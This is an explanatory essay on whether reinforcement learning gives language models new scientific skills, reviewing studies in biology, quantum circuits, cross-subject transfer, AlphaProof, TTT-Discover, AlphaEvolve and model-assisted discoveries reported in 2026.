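Fesser and colleagues used three tasks and held back some cases of each to test the model on unfamiliar biology. In the first, the model names the disease that results from a mutated gene, given the chain of molecular interactions the gene belongs to. The held-back cases involve different chains. In the second, it picks the best drug target from five genes for a given disease and cell type, and the held-back cases involve hepatoblastoma, a liver cancer. In the third, it predicts what a protein does, and the held-back cases come from two species.

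The table shows how SFT changed Qwen3-4B's scores. For the first two tasks, the score is the percentage of correct answers. The protein score runs from 0 to 100 and measures overlap with the known functions.

| Task | Cases | Before training | Best result of SFT | After 32 passes of SFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disease | Familiar | 59.3 | 89.0 | 85.2 |
| Disease | Unfamiliar | 58.2 | 75.5 | 71.0 |
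| Drug target | Familiar | 22.6 | 91.1 | 88.6 |
| Drug target | Unfamiliar | 20.2 | 62.7 | 56.9 |
| Protein function | Familiar | 12.6 | 38.2 | 33.2 |
| Protein function | Unfamiliar | 10.8 | 36.4 | 29.1 |

On the drug-target task, the untrained model did about as well as chance, which is 20% for a choice among five genes. It had no practice in reading the numbers from the second model. Reading them is the closest example in these studies to a missing primitive skill, and the model learned it through SFT.

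On the disease task, however, Qwen was already right more than half the time, although the dataset included 37 diseases. One sample question asks which disease a mutation in the gene SOD1 contributes to. The answer is amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), and SOD1 is one of the best-known ALS genes, so a model could answer from memory without following the interactions. Fesser and colleagues acknowledge that they graded only the final answers and cannot fully distinguish reasoning from such shortcuts.

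Too much SFT made the models worse at unfamiliar cases. The paper's discussion section gives an 18-point drop on the drug-target task, but its main table shows a drop of at most about six points.

Reinforcement learning started from the best versions of the models from supervised fine-tuning. It improved results on both familiar and unfamiliar cases, usually more on the unfamiliar ones. Accuracy on questions about unfamiliar diseases rose by about 5 points, and Qwen3-4B's score on proteins from unfamiliar species rose by about 8. Gemma gained 15 points on hepatoblastoma and 8 on the diseases it had trained on. These gains are measured from the end of the first pass of reinforcement learning, not from the end of supervised fine-tuning. The smaller Qwen model got worse at picking drug targets when reinforcement learning began, so part of its later gain only made up for that drop.

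A second experiment gives better evidence. The researchers fixed the total at eight passes through the data and varied how many were SFT rather than reinforcement learning. One to three passes of SFT followed by reinforcement learning gave the best accuracy on unfamiliar disease questions, about 78%. Eight passes of SFT gave 71% for the smaller Qwen model and 68% for Gemma. Reinforcement learning alone also did worse than the mixtures. The comparison favours reinforcement learning somewhat, because the model attempts every problem eight times in each reinforcement learning pass, which uses far more computing power than a pass of SFT.

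SFT also needed more trainable parameters than reinforcement learning, about 16 times as many in the best combinations. This fits the finding by Morris and colleagues that reinforcement learning can work through very small updates. Most likely, SFT taught the models to connect the biological data with the answers, and reinforcement learning made them apply those connections more reliably to new cases. Because SFT had already supplied the skill, the results are weak evidence about whether reinforcement learning could have done so.

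### Expert discussions and the limits of pass@k

Yin and colleagues started with a public mailing list where scientists asked each other for help with CRISPR gene editing between 2013 and 2023. They used a language model to turn the exchanges into 3,332 five-option multiple-choice questions about topics such as why an experiment failed or which enzyme to use. They kept 661 questions for testing and trained on the rest with GRPO, using four rollouts per question and two passes through the set, for a total of only about 21,000 attempts.

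Even so, reinforcement learning raised accuracy by more than 15 points for models such as Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. The study used no supervised fine-tuning (SFT) before reinforcement learning, so the gain came from the rewards. The models trained with reinforcement learning also beat copies trained with SFT by more than 10 points. The SFT copy of the smallest model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, partly memorised its examples, scoring 68.8% on the training questions and 50.2% on the test.

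Yin and colleagues then compared pass@k before and after training, for k up to 16. For the models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, the trained version stayed clearly ahead. For the 1.5-billion-parameter model, the lead shrank as k grew. They conclude that larger models can acquire new knowledge from reinforcement learning, while small ones only become more reliable.

The test cannot support that conclusion. With five options, random guessing is right at least once in 16 attempts 97% of the time. If an untrained model does worse than that, it must be repeating the same wrong letter or failing to answer in the required format. The larger models' lead therefore shows that training changed some of the answers they gave consistently, but not that they can now produce something they couldn't before, because every model can write any of the five letters.

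Lucky guesses are common in multiple choice, so rewarding them may have taught some of the models laboratory facts. But the test questions were new, so a fact learned this way would help only if a training question and a test question both depended on it. GPT-4o wrote all the wrong options, so the models may also have learned what a wrong option looks like.

The model's explanations improved less than its answers. Yin and colleagues looked at ten questions that the model got wrong before training and right afterwards. The new reasoning was sound for some questions, but for others it was still flawed, or the model simply asserted that one option fitted best.

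### Quantum circuits

A quantum circuit applies a series of operations, called gates, to qubits, the quantum counterpart of bits. To simulate n qubits, a classical computer tracks 2ⁿ numbers, so five qubits need 32 and six need 64. It updates the numbers after each gate. The squared size of each number gives the probability of one outcome.

Ip and colleagues asked Qwen3-8B to predict the outcome probabilities of random circuits. They trained one copy with SFT on worked solutions that write out the whole list after every gate. They trained a second copy with SFT on a mixture of circuits, mathematics and code, and then with GRPO. GRPO rewarded a prediction only if its probabilities were within a set distance of the true ones. If the true probabilities are 50–50 and the model predicts 52–48, the distance is 0.02, which fails the 0.01 limit for circuits with fixed gates but passes the 0.05 limit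 for circuits with adjustable rotations.

All the training circuits had one to five qubits. The table gives a score between 0 and 1 for naming the right outcomes:

| Model | Fixed gates, 1–5 qubits | Fixed gates, 6–7 qubits | With rotations, 1–5 qubits | With rotations, 6–7 qubits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.616 | 0.476 | 0.724 | 0.428 |
| SFT on circuits | 0.988 | 0.000 | 0.952 | 0.084 |
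| SFT on the mixture, then GRPO | 0.967 | 0.045 | 0.918 | 0.265 |

In the last row, the untrained model beat both trained copies, so training had damaged an ability that Qwen already had. The copy trained with GRPO did better than the copy with SFT alone, which Ip and colleagues present as a sign that GRPO helps a model generalise to larger circuits. But the two copies had different SFT data, so the mathematics and code may explain some of the difference between them.

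In one six-qubit example, both trained copies wrote a list of 32 numbers, the length they had used for five qubits, instead of 64. The copy with SFT alone then gave outcomes with five digits instead of six. The copy with GRPO gave six-digit outcomes, which were correct even though its working was not.

SFT supplied most of the skill here too. Without the worked steps, SFT on the same fixed-gate circuits reached only 0.571 on one to five qubits, below the untrained model. GRPO led to one habit that the circuit solutions never showed. When a gate changed nothing, the model wrote that the state stayed the same instead of copying out all 32 numbers. This resembles the shortcuts in the letter-rewriting grammar, but the phrase is ordinary English and Qwen may well have used it before, so it is best counted as a rare strategy that became common. Shorter answers mattered because, after the first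 stage, many answers on circuits with rotations ran past the token limit.

### Transfer to other subjects

The biology and quantum studies tested models on new cases of the task they were trained on. *Breaking Barriers* (Hu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) tested whether training in one subject helps with another. It first compared 18 openly available models with their versions from before reinforcement learning, on 16 tests of mathematics, programming, medicine, law, finance and fact-checking. On average, accuracy rose by 2.9 points in the subjects a model had trained on and fell by 3.2 points in the others.

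The results behind those averages vary widely. Three models lost more than 20 points each on other subjects, while the remaining 15 gained 1.3 points on average. Eight of the 18 got worse even at the subject they were trained on. Some scores are also too low to measure reasoning. A model trained on finance fell from 3.3% to 1.3% on PubMedQA, where the answer is yes, no or maybe and guessing would score about a third. The model was probably failing to answer in the expected form both before and after training.

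The researchers' own training runs are easier to interpret. They took a 1.5-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek had distilled from R1 and used GRPO to train one copy on mathematics, one on programming, and one on other subjects that depend on knowledge, with 40,000 problems each. No copy improved significantly across the subjects it had not trained on. The mathematics copy improved at programming but got worse at the knowledge subjects. The copy trained on knowledge subjects improved at mathematics but got worse at the knowledge tests.

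Hu and colleagues argue that practice in mathematics helps with code, and vice versa, because both proceed by exact steps, while law and medicine share no such pattern. A simpler explanation for part of the result may be missing knowledge. A small model that lacks medical or legal facts cannot learn them by practicing mathematics, and reinforcement learning on 40,000 questions adds few of them.

They repeated the mathematics run with another algorithm and another base model. The figures are changes in percentage points:

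| Base model and algorithm | Mathematics | Other subjects |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's 1.5-billion-parameter model, GRPO | +3.1 | −1.8 |
| The same model, DAPO | +4.0 | −1.3 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, GRPO | +6.5 | +1.4 |

They read all three rows as evidence of poor transfer, because the gain in mathematics is about five points larger in each. But Llama's gain on other subjects is statistically significant, so reinforcement learning in one subject does not always make a model worse at others. Unlike DeepSeek's model, Llama had not already been distilled on long reasoning, so it may have had more general habits left to learn.

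In the biology results, reinforcement learning helped most on unfamiliar cases. This need not conflict with Hu and colleagues' findings, because the biology cases were much closer to the training tasks. A model that has learned to pick drug targets for four diseases faces the same question, in the same format, for a fifth, whereas Hu and colleagues changed the subject, the format and the required knowledge together. The transfer in the textbook study was also within one science, as practice on physics exercises helped Llama with olympiad physics problems.

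None of the 16 tests covers chemistry or physics, so how far training in one natural science helps with another remains largely untested. FutureHouse does not expect its chemistry model, ether0, to do well even in inorganic chemistry, because nearly all its training molecules were organic. It also reports that the long training on chemistry removed the underlying Mistral model's ability to follow general instructions and hold a conversation.

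## Whether such training can lead to new science

ether0 and the other science models learned from questions whose answers people already knew. Many people expect the same kind of training to go further, and their argument has three steps:

1. Science is verifiable. A computer can check a proof, and an experiment can check a prediction.
2. Reinforcement learning improves whatever a check can score, as it has in mathematics and programming.
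3. Reinforcement learning will therefore lead to new science.

The second premise needs qualifying, because nobody has ever passed the check on an open problem. The conclusion therefore holds only if failed attempts can earn partial credit or skills learned on solved problems carry over to unsolved ones.

Richard Sutton, who won the Turing Award for his work on reinforcement learning, gives a more general reason to accept the conclusion. According to The Decoder's *Turing Award winner Richard Sutton says pure generative AI can't do real science*, he thinks discovery requires variation, evaluation and selective retention. A model trained only to imitate produces plenty of variations but has no way to evaluate them, so a valuable new idea appears once and is lost. A proof checker, a set of software tests or the result of a game supplies that evaluation. Sutton therefore considers AlphaZero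 and Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, capable of real discovery.

Reinforcement learning provides all three, but so does a program that saves a frozen model's best attempts in a file and prompts the model to improve them. Sutton makes a good case for evaluation, but his argument doesn't settle whether the model itself has to learn anything.

### Theories that take centuries to test

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel rejects the first premise. In the third century BC, Aristarchus of Samos proposed that the Earth moves around the sun. If it does, nearby stars should appear to shift slightly against distant ones as the Earth moves along its orbit. Nobody could see this shift, called stellar parallax, so astronomers had a good reason to reject the theory. The stars are so far away that even the nearest shifts by less than two arcseconds, too little for the naked eye to detect. Friedrich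 Bessel was the first to measure the shift successfully, in 1838, more than two thousand years after Aristarchus.

A reward based on the evidence of the time would have trained a model away from the right theory. Patel says the same about 1543, when Copernicus revived the idea that the Earth circles the sun. Copernicus's model predicted the planets' positions less accurately than Ptolemy's Earth-centred model, and it was no simpler. It did explain naturally why planets sometimes seem to move backwards, and it implied the phases of Venus that Galileo saw in 1610. But Tycho Brahe's rival system, in which the planets circle the sun and the sun circles the Earth, did both as well.

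A fixed rule for handling failed predictions would not have helped either. When Uranus strayed from its predicted path, astronomers who trusted Newton's theory looked for an unseen planet and found Neptune in 1846. When Mercury's orbit also failed to fit, they looked for another planet, Vulcan, but it does not exist, and Einstein's general relativity explained the orbit in 1915. Patel concludes that nobody can easily build a reinforcement-learning loop for big conceptual breakthroughs.

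The best reply is that a model could practise on scientific questions with quick answers and apply the judgement it gained to slower ones, so the reward need not come from the breakthrough itself. Patel points out that astronomers made progress long before 1838, using a mixture of judgement and rules of thumb that nobody can fully put into words. A network can learn this kind of judgement, as AlphaZero did when it learned to evaluate chess positions. Human scientists also have to learn this way, because some questions take longer than a lifetime to settle.

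This reply depends on skills transferring between subjects, and the evidence that they do is mixed. Hu and colleagues found that training in one subject often failed to help in others. But The Economist's *AI companies want to become frontier scientific researchers* describes preliminary work led by Yong Liu of Shanghai Jiao Tong University, in which training a Qwen model on protein-folding questions also improved its general reasoning. Another difficulty is that AlphaZero had millions of finished games to learn from, while there have been few scientific revolutions, and their outcomes are already in the training data of today's models.

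*GIANTS* (He-Yueya, Singh and Gao, 2026) trains a model with a substitute reward. The model reads the papers that a later paper built on and predicts the later paper's main insight, earning more reward the closer its prediction is to the real one. The benchmark has 17,000 examples from eight fields. A separate model, trained to predict which research will attract citations, ranked the trained model's insights above the base model's in 68% of comparisons. The training therefore made the model better at proposing ideas that resemble successful papers. However, a reward for resembling accepted work could count against ideas that overturn it. In 1543, such a reward would probably have favoured Ptolemy's astronomy over Copernicus's.

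A more modest reply is that much of science is nothing like the dispute over the Earth's motion. In Axios' *AI is changing math* (2026), Tom Brown, a co-founder of Anthropic, says that many aspects of science are "a combination of engineering plus mathematics". A computer can check a proof or time a program within minutes or hours, and a laboratory can test a molecule within weeks. Patel's objection is weak for work like this.

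### Reinforcement learning on the problem itself

A model can train on the very problem it is trying to solve, or on variants of it. Hubert, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning*, describe AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system that does this for proofs written in Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every step. It works in four stages:

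1. A network with 3 billion parameters trains on about 300 billion tokens of code and mathematics, and then on about 300,000 proof steps from Mathlib, Lean's public library.
2. A language model translates about a million problems from ordinary language into about 80 million Lean statements. Faulty translations still help, because the network can practise on any statement that it might prove or disprove.
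3. The network tries to prove or disprove the statements, using a search like AlphaZero's to explore possible next steps. It then trains on the proofs and disproofs that Lean accepts.
4. For a hard new problem, a language model writes hundreds of thousands of variants, such as simpler cases, generalisations and possible intermediate results. The network repeats the third stage on these variants and on the problem itself.

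The third stage trains only on successes, as did the rejection fine-tuning that made a model copy invalid steps in the letter-rewriting grammar. AlphaProof avoids that problem because Lean rejects any proof with an invalid step.

The table gives the percentage of problems solved. A TPU is one of Google's AI chips, and the Putnam is a competition for undergraduates.

| Method | Computing per problem | Past olympiad problems | Putnam problems |
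|---|---|---|---|
| Search | 2 TPU-minutes | 33.2 | 27.9 |
| Search | 12 TPU-hours | 43.7 | 39.4 |
| Training on variants | 50 TPU-days | 53.9 | 45.5 |
| Training on variants | 500 TPU-days | 58.3 | 56.1 |

At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, AlphaProof solved three of the five problems outside geometry, each after two to three days of training on variants of that problem. Only five human contestants solved the hardest of the three. The two problems AlphaProof did not solve were both in combinatorics.

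Hubert and colleagues say that training on variants often solves problems that more search cannot. The table is weaker evidence for this than it looks, because the training used 500 TPU-days, a thousand times as much computing as the longest search, which used 12 TPU-hours. Extending the search from 2 minutes to 12 hours, a 360-fold increase, raised the share of olympiad problems solved by 10.5 percentage points. If each doubling kept adding as much, another thousandfold increase would bring search to about 56%, close to the 58.3% that training reached. Nobody ran the search that long, and its gains may well level off sooner.

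The third stage provides better evidence of acquired skill. Hubert and colleagues tested copies of the network from different points in training with increasing amounts of search, which is similar to measuring pass@k at increasing k. The final network solved about 30% of past olympiad problems with 300 search steps. They report that earlier copies could not reach that level even with far more search, so the curves did not cross, unlike those of Yue and colleagues. Some of the gain may come from greater fluency in Lean rather than better mathematics, since the fine-tuning before this stage contained only about 5 million tokens of proof steps.

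Olympiad problems have known solutions, so solving one is not a discovery. Yuksekgonul, Koceja and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Discover at Test Time*, trained on problems where the best possible answer is unknown. Their method, TTT-Discover, starts with OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b and repeats the following steps 50 times:

1. It picks eight earlier solutions from a store, favouring those that have led to the highest scores but also giving rarely tried ones a chance.
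2. The model makes 64 attempts to improve each one, usually by writing code.
3. A program scores every attempt, for example by how fast the code runs, and adds the results to the store.
4. The model trains on the scores.

A run involves 25,600 attempts and costs about $500. At the end the researchers keep the best solution, and the average quality of the attempts does not matter. They therefore replaced the usual objective with one that strongly favours the best attempts. The weight of an attempt with score R is

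weight = e^(βR) ÷ (average of e^(βR) over the group) − 1

where a larger β favours the top scores more. Suppose three attempts score 1, 2 and 3. GRPO would give them advantages of −1.22, 0 and +1.22. With β set to 2, the new weights are −0.95, −0.65 and +1.60, so training now discourages the middling attempt as well.

One of the problems, posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, concerns ways to split the whole numbers from 1 to 2n into two sets of equal size. For each split, one subtracts every member of the second set from every member of the first and counts how often the most common difference occurs. Erdős asked how small that count can be, as a share of n, when n is very large. The best human construction put an upper bound of 0.380927 on the smallest possible share, and TTT-Discover lowered the bound to 0.380876. TTT-Discover also improved a bound in another mathematical problem, wrote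 programs that would have won two past programming contests, and produced the fastest known code for TriMul, an operation used in predicting protein structures. It failed to beat the record in a third mathematical problem and in a second contest for fast GPU code.

For TriMul, Yuksekgonul and colleagues tested which parts of the method mattered. Each version made the same number of attempts:

| Training | Reuse of earlier solutions | Best running time (millionths of a second) |
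|---|---|---|
| None | No | 5,352 |
| Usual objective | No | 5,329 |
| Objective that favours the best attempts | No | 5,274 |
| None | Yes | 2,061 |
| Usual objective | Yes | 1,986 |
| Objective that favours the best attempts | Yes | 1,203 |
| Best human program | – | 1,371 |

Reusing earlier solutions cut the time by more than 60% without any training, while training without reuse achieved almost nothing. Combining the two beat the best human program. Training therefore helped the model find a solution that the frozen model did not find in 25,600 attempts, even with reuse. Most pass@k studies allow far fewer attempts, but this comparison covers only one problem.

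The winning program was a new combination of familiar techniques. It merged small operations to reduce memory traffic, used lower-precision numbers, and left the largest multiplications to an existing library. The contest's organisers described it as similar to the best human solutions but better executed. The run is therefore evidence that the model got better at combining skills, with no sign that it acquired a new primitive skill.

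Higher scores also do not always mean better science. TTT-Discover raised the benchmark score from 0.64 to 0.71 on a task of removing noise from measurements of gene activity. Eric Sun, a biologist at MIT who reviewed the result, warned that such gains may not help anyone learn more biology. The method also currently needs a graded score, which a proof checker does not give to unfinished proofs.

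### Discovery without any learning

AlphaEvolve, another Google DeepMind system, searches without changing the model. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) describes how a language model proposes changes to a program, an automatic evaluator scores the results, and the better programs go back into the prompt for the next round. The programs are often search methods themselves, so one good proposal can lead to a long, low-compute search for the desired mathematical object. *New Bounds for Zarankiewicz Numbers via Reinforced LLM Evolutionary Search* (2026) explains that this all happens while the system is running, without any training on the problem.

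AlphaEvolve lowered the bound in the Erdős problem from 0.380927 to 0.380924 before TTT-Discover lowered it further. AlphaEvolve still holds the record that TTT-Discover failed to beat, with a score of 0.9610 against TTT-Discover's 0.9591. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because AlphaEvolve used Google's proprietary Gemini models and its users suggested some mathematical ideas.

Repeated sampling, an even simpler method, also set a record. Yuksekgonul and colleagues had the frozen gpt-oss-120b make 25,600 separate attempts at the Erdős problem, with neither training nor reuse, and the best one gave 0.380906, which beat AlphaEvolve's bound. Repeated sampling can therefore produce a new result from a model's existing abilities. The developers had already trained these models in several stages, including reinforcement learning, so earlier training may have supplied the skills, but the discoveries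 required no new learning.

Newer systems leave more of the search to the model. In *AgentDiscover* (2026), an agent decides which ideas to pursue, and the surrounding software does little besides score the results and occasionally clear the agent's context.

### General models and the results of 2026

The best-known discoveries of 2026 came from general-purpose models. In November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, and the company's model Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Associated Press' *Anthropic worker claims to have solved a Holy Grail of math problems* (2026) reports that they released the proof as 17 million lines of Lean. Hindustan Times' *The Most Famous Problem in Math Was Just Solved by AI* reports that two independent groups announced the next day that they had full confidence in it.

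Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* reports that Alpöge started from Sergei Stepanov's 1969 proof of a similar statement in a simpler setting. Stepanov used a technique from calculus that does not work for whole numbers. Alpöge replaced it with a chain of transformations, and Claude worked out how long the chain had to be. Alpöge credits Claude with the crucial steps and says he is not yet an expert in the parts Claude worked out.

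People contributed less to the algorithm for 3-SAT, the problem of finding on-off settings for n switches that satisfy a list of rules, each involving three switches. There are 2ⁿ possible settings. Many computer scientists believed the exponential time hypothesis, which held that every method needs a number of steps that grows exponentially with n. In *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (October 2026), Anthropic presented a method whose running time grows more slowly than that, and said that an internal Claude model had found the core algorithm without human input. OpenAI's model also disproved the hypothesis, and Geekweek's *Sztuczna inteligencja obaliła słynną hipotezę. Matematycy łapią się za głowy* reports that the two companies' models reached nearly identical proofs on the same day, 16 October.

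In biology, OpenAI reported in *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* (November 2026) that its general models had designed new proteins by reasoning and writing code. Specialised biology models helped to supply sequences and choose candidates. In laboratory tests, designs based on GPT-6.2's work showed signs of binding to all five targets. About 11% of the designs bound, according to UA.News's summary of a Nature news report.

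These results show that models trained with current methods can produce new mathematics and useful new molecules. They are much less informative about where the skills came from, because all of these models had gone through pretraining and several later stages. Some also had help from people or other models, or used large amounts of computing, at the time of the discovery.

An earlier result from Anthropic shows that the way people use a model can matter a great deal. Employees asked Claude to attempt the Riemann hypothesis, and the first run failed. Axios reports that they then encouraged it with prompts such as "believe in yourself". Claude coordinated about 60 copies of itself for a day and a half and improved a bound related to the hypothesis. Anthropic suggests the model was sceptical at first because its training text describes open problems as very hard and AI as limited. Extra computing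 or luck may explain the success better than the encouragement does. Either way, the company describes no new training between the failure and the success, only new prompts.

### What the laboratories disclose

Companies have published far more about these proofs than about the training behind them. International Business Times' *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis* notes that Alpöge's announcement did not even give the version of Claude.

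In some cases outsiders cannot tell whether the model trained on the open problem itself. OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts on 6 October, according to Enter.co's *OpenAI dice que su IA refutó la Hipótesis del Tiempo Exponencial*. The Economist reports speculation that they were a by-product of a training run that gave the model unsolved problems and rewarded formal proofs. That would make them similar to the results of TTT-Discover. They would be better evidence of general skill if the model had never trained on those problems.

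The number of failures also matters. If a model had a 1% chance of solving each of 30,000 open problems, it would solve about 300, and a list of only those 300 would make it seem much more reliable than it is. UA.News' *OpenAI presents three claimed scientific results* says that an advisory panel created by OpenAI has recommended that companies publish how they select their tasks. Enter.co reports that OpenAI has agreed to release all the raw data on its 3-SAT result, which should at least show how the model reached that proof.

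It is also unclear what the training data included. Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University used OpenAI's Codex while they worked on the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. In September, OpenAI announced that its own agents had solved a version of the problem. According to Smithsonian Magazine, Buckmaster says that OpenAI employees told him the model had not looked up user data, but that they did not answer when he asked whether it had been trained on the pair's sessions. No public evidence shows that it was, but if so, the model could have learned some of the steps from unpublished human work.

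To measure what reinforcement learning contributed to these discoveries, a laboratory would have to give the same open problem to the finished model and to a copy from before reinforcement learning, with the same tools and number of attempts. No laboratory appears to have published such a comparison for any of them. The best substitutes are the tests on AlphaProof and TTT-Discover, which used smaller models on problems that are much easier to score.

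### Choosing what to investigate

A scientist also has to decide which experiment to run and what its result means. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, October 2026) tested these skills on eight open-ended tasks in AI research. The model designed the experiments and drew the conclusions, while the same coding agent always ran the experiments, so programming skill could not affect the comparison. Claude Opus 5.5 matched the best attempt on each task among 24 recruited experts while using less than half as much computing for its experiments. By this measure, models have doubled their efficiency about every three months since December 2025.

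Epoch AI, a research group, reported less favourable results in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, published in November 2026. It gave six recent models tasks from its own work and graded the results by hand against the standard it expects of employees. No model met that standard on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two are about equal on Epoch's index of benchmarks. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempts and had trouble identifying the main findings. They also favoured their own output over better human work.

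The two results are compatible. Each TasteVal task has a measurable goal, and a poor experiment soon gets a poor score. Epoch AI's staff judged whether a finished piece of work was good, including whether it stressed the right things, which no automatic check can do well. Models seem to be strong where reinforcement learning can get a reward and weaker where it cannot, as the verification argument predicts. But neither study compared models before and after reinforcement learning, so something else could explain the pattern. For example, tasks with clear goals may be easier to improve at, whatever the training method.

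Models' preference for their own work matters most for Sutton's argument. If a model cannot recognise that another answer is better than its own, it cannot reliably evaluate answers without an outside check.

An earlier benchmark, *InquiTree* (2026), tested agents on research questions taken from 30 published papers. The agents did worse on papers that appeared after their training data ended, and the researchers concluded that models could not yet advance science on their own. Given the autumn's results, that conclusion no longer holds for mathematics. The agents' weaker performance on later papers is still a useful warning that models tested on published research may remember answers instead of working them out.

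### Models that know only the past

One way to rule out remembered answers is to train a model only on old text and see whether it can make discoveries that came later. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind has asked whether a model trained on text up to 1911 could arrive at general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915.

Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026), in *Introducing talkie*, describe a 13-billion-parameter model trained on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931. They propose testing such models on later inventions, such as Sikorsky's helicopter and Turing's 1936 paper on computable numbers, but report no results. They used a form of reinforcement learning, with Claude as the judge, but only to make the model better at following instructions.

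They did test whether such models could learn to program. The models were given a few example programs in Python, a language from the 1990s, and had 100 attempts at each new task. They solved only tasks that were very simple or needed small changes to an example. In the best case, a model was given a function that encodes a message by shifting each letter five places, and it wrote the decoder by changing a plus sign to a minus sign. Larger models solved more of these tasks, but none were trained on programming with reinforcement learning.

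*GPT-1900 Contradiction RL v6* describes the closest thing to the full test, a model called GPT-1900. The model was trained on 22 billion tokens from before 1900, then on physics texts, and then by reinforcement learning on observations that the physics of the time could not explain, such as the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of metal. The prompts describe the evidence, and the model has to reason about why existing theories fail. It scored 0.58 on a set of such questions.

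That score is hard to interpret without knowing how the same model scored before reinforcement learning, and how it handles kinds of contradictions it had not practised on. The task is also much easier than the one physicists faced in 1900. The prompt includes the crucial observations and the fact that they conflict with the model's theory, whereas the physicists had to work out which of many puzzling results mattered. The result therefore doesn't yet show that reinforcement learning led to a discovery.

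Such tests also have to account for later text that leaks into the training data, because some old books carry modern introductions and some documents have the wrong date. talkie learned about the United Nations and the division of Germany, although its training text should stop at the end of 1930. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) measures such leaks with 2,344 events from 1700 to 2025. It calculates how probable each event's description is under a model, and also asks the model about the event. Descriptions should become less probable after the cutoff, and a correct answer about a later event suggests a leak. Reinforcement learning adds another risk, because a modern model used as a judge can pass on modern ideas through the rewards.

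A failure to discover quantum theory would not prove much either, because a small model may just be weak. The K2 Team pretrained its largest model on almost 700 times as much text as GPT-1900 had, and nobody can collect that much text from before 1900.

### What a discovery implies about new skills

A result can be new to the world even when the model already knew every operation behind it, so the proof of the Riemann hypothesis does not show that reinforcement learning gave Claude mathematical skills that pretraining did not. For example, sampling alone produced a record on the Erdős problem, and the fastest TriMul program combined known techniques. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis may have needed new skills, but nobody has yet analysed it closely enough to tell.

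Even if the sceptics are right that reinforcement learning can only recombine what a model already knows, it could still lead to new science. Every proof that the proof checker Lean accepts is a chain of steps from a few axioms, each allowed by a fixed set of rules. A model that only chained those steps could in principle prove any theorem that Lean can express and that follows from the axioms. In practice, there are too many possible chains to search. Choosing steps better, or finding a useful intermediate result, can therefore let a model prove a theorem it couldn't reach before, without any new basic skill.

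Hubert and colleagues expect theory building to be harder, since it adds new concepts to mathematics instead of working with a fixed library. New concepts are usually defined in terms of older ones, so the difficult part is knowing which of the many possible definitions will prove useful. Patel doubts that anyone can reward this kind of judgement.

Combining existing ideas and evidence has also produced major theories outside mathematics. In Patel's account, Darwin based his theory of natural selection on fossils, the geographic distribution of species, pigeon breeding and Charles Lyell's case for a very old Earth. Alfred Russel Wallace reached the same theory at about the same time, which suggests that the necessary ideas and evidence had become available to anyone who could combine them. The matching 3-SAT proofs by OpenAI's and Anthropic's models may have a similar explanation, though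 the two companies may also have tried the problem as soon as their models were good enough.

In the natural sciences, recombining ideas cannot replace a missing measurement. Aristarchus could not have worked out the distance to the stars by reasoning alone, and OpenAI needed a laboratory to find out which of its proteins bind. Human scientists overcome this limit with experiments, and a model can too if someone runs the experiment and puts the result in its context.
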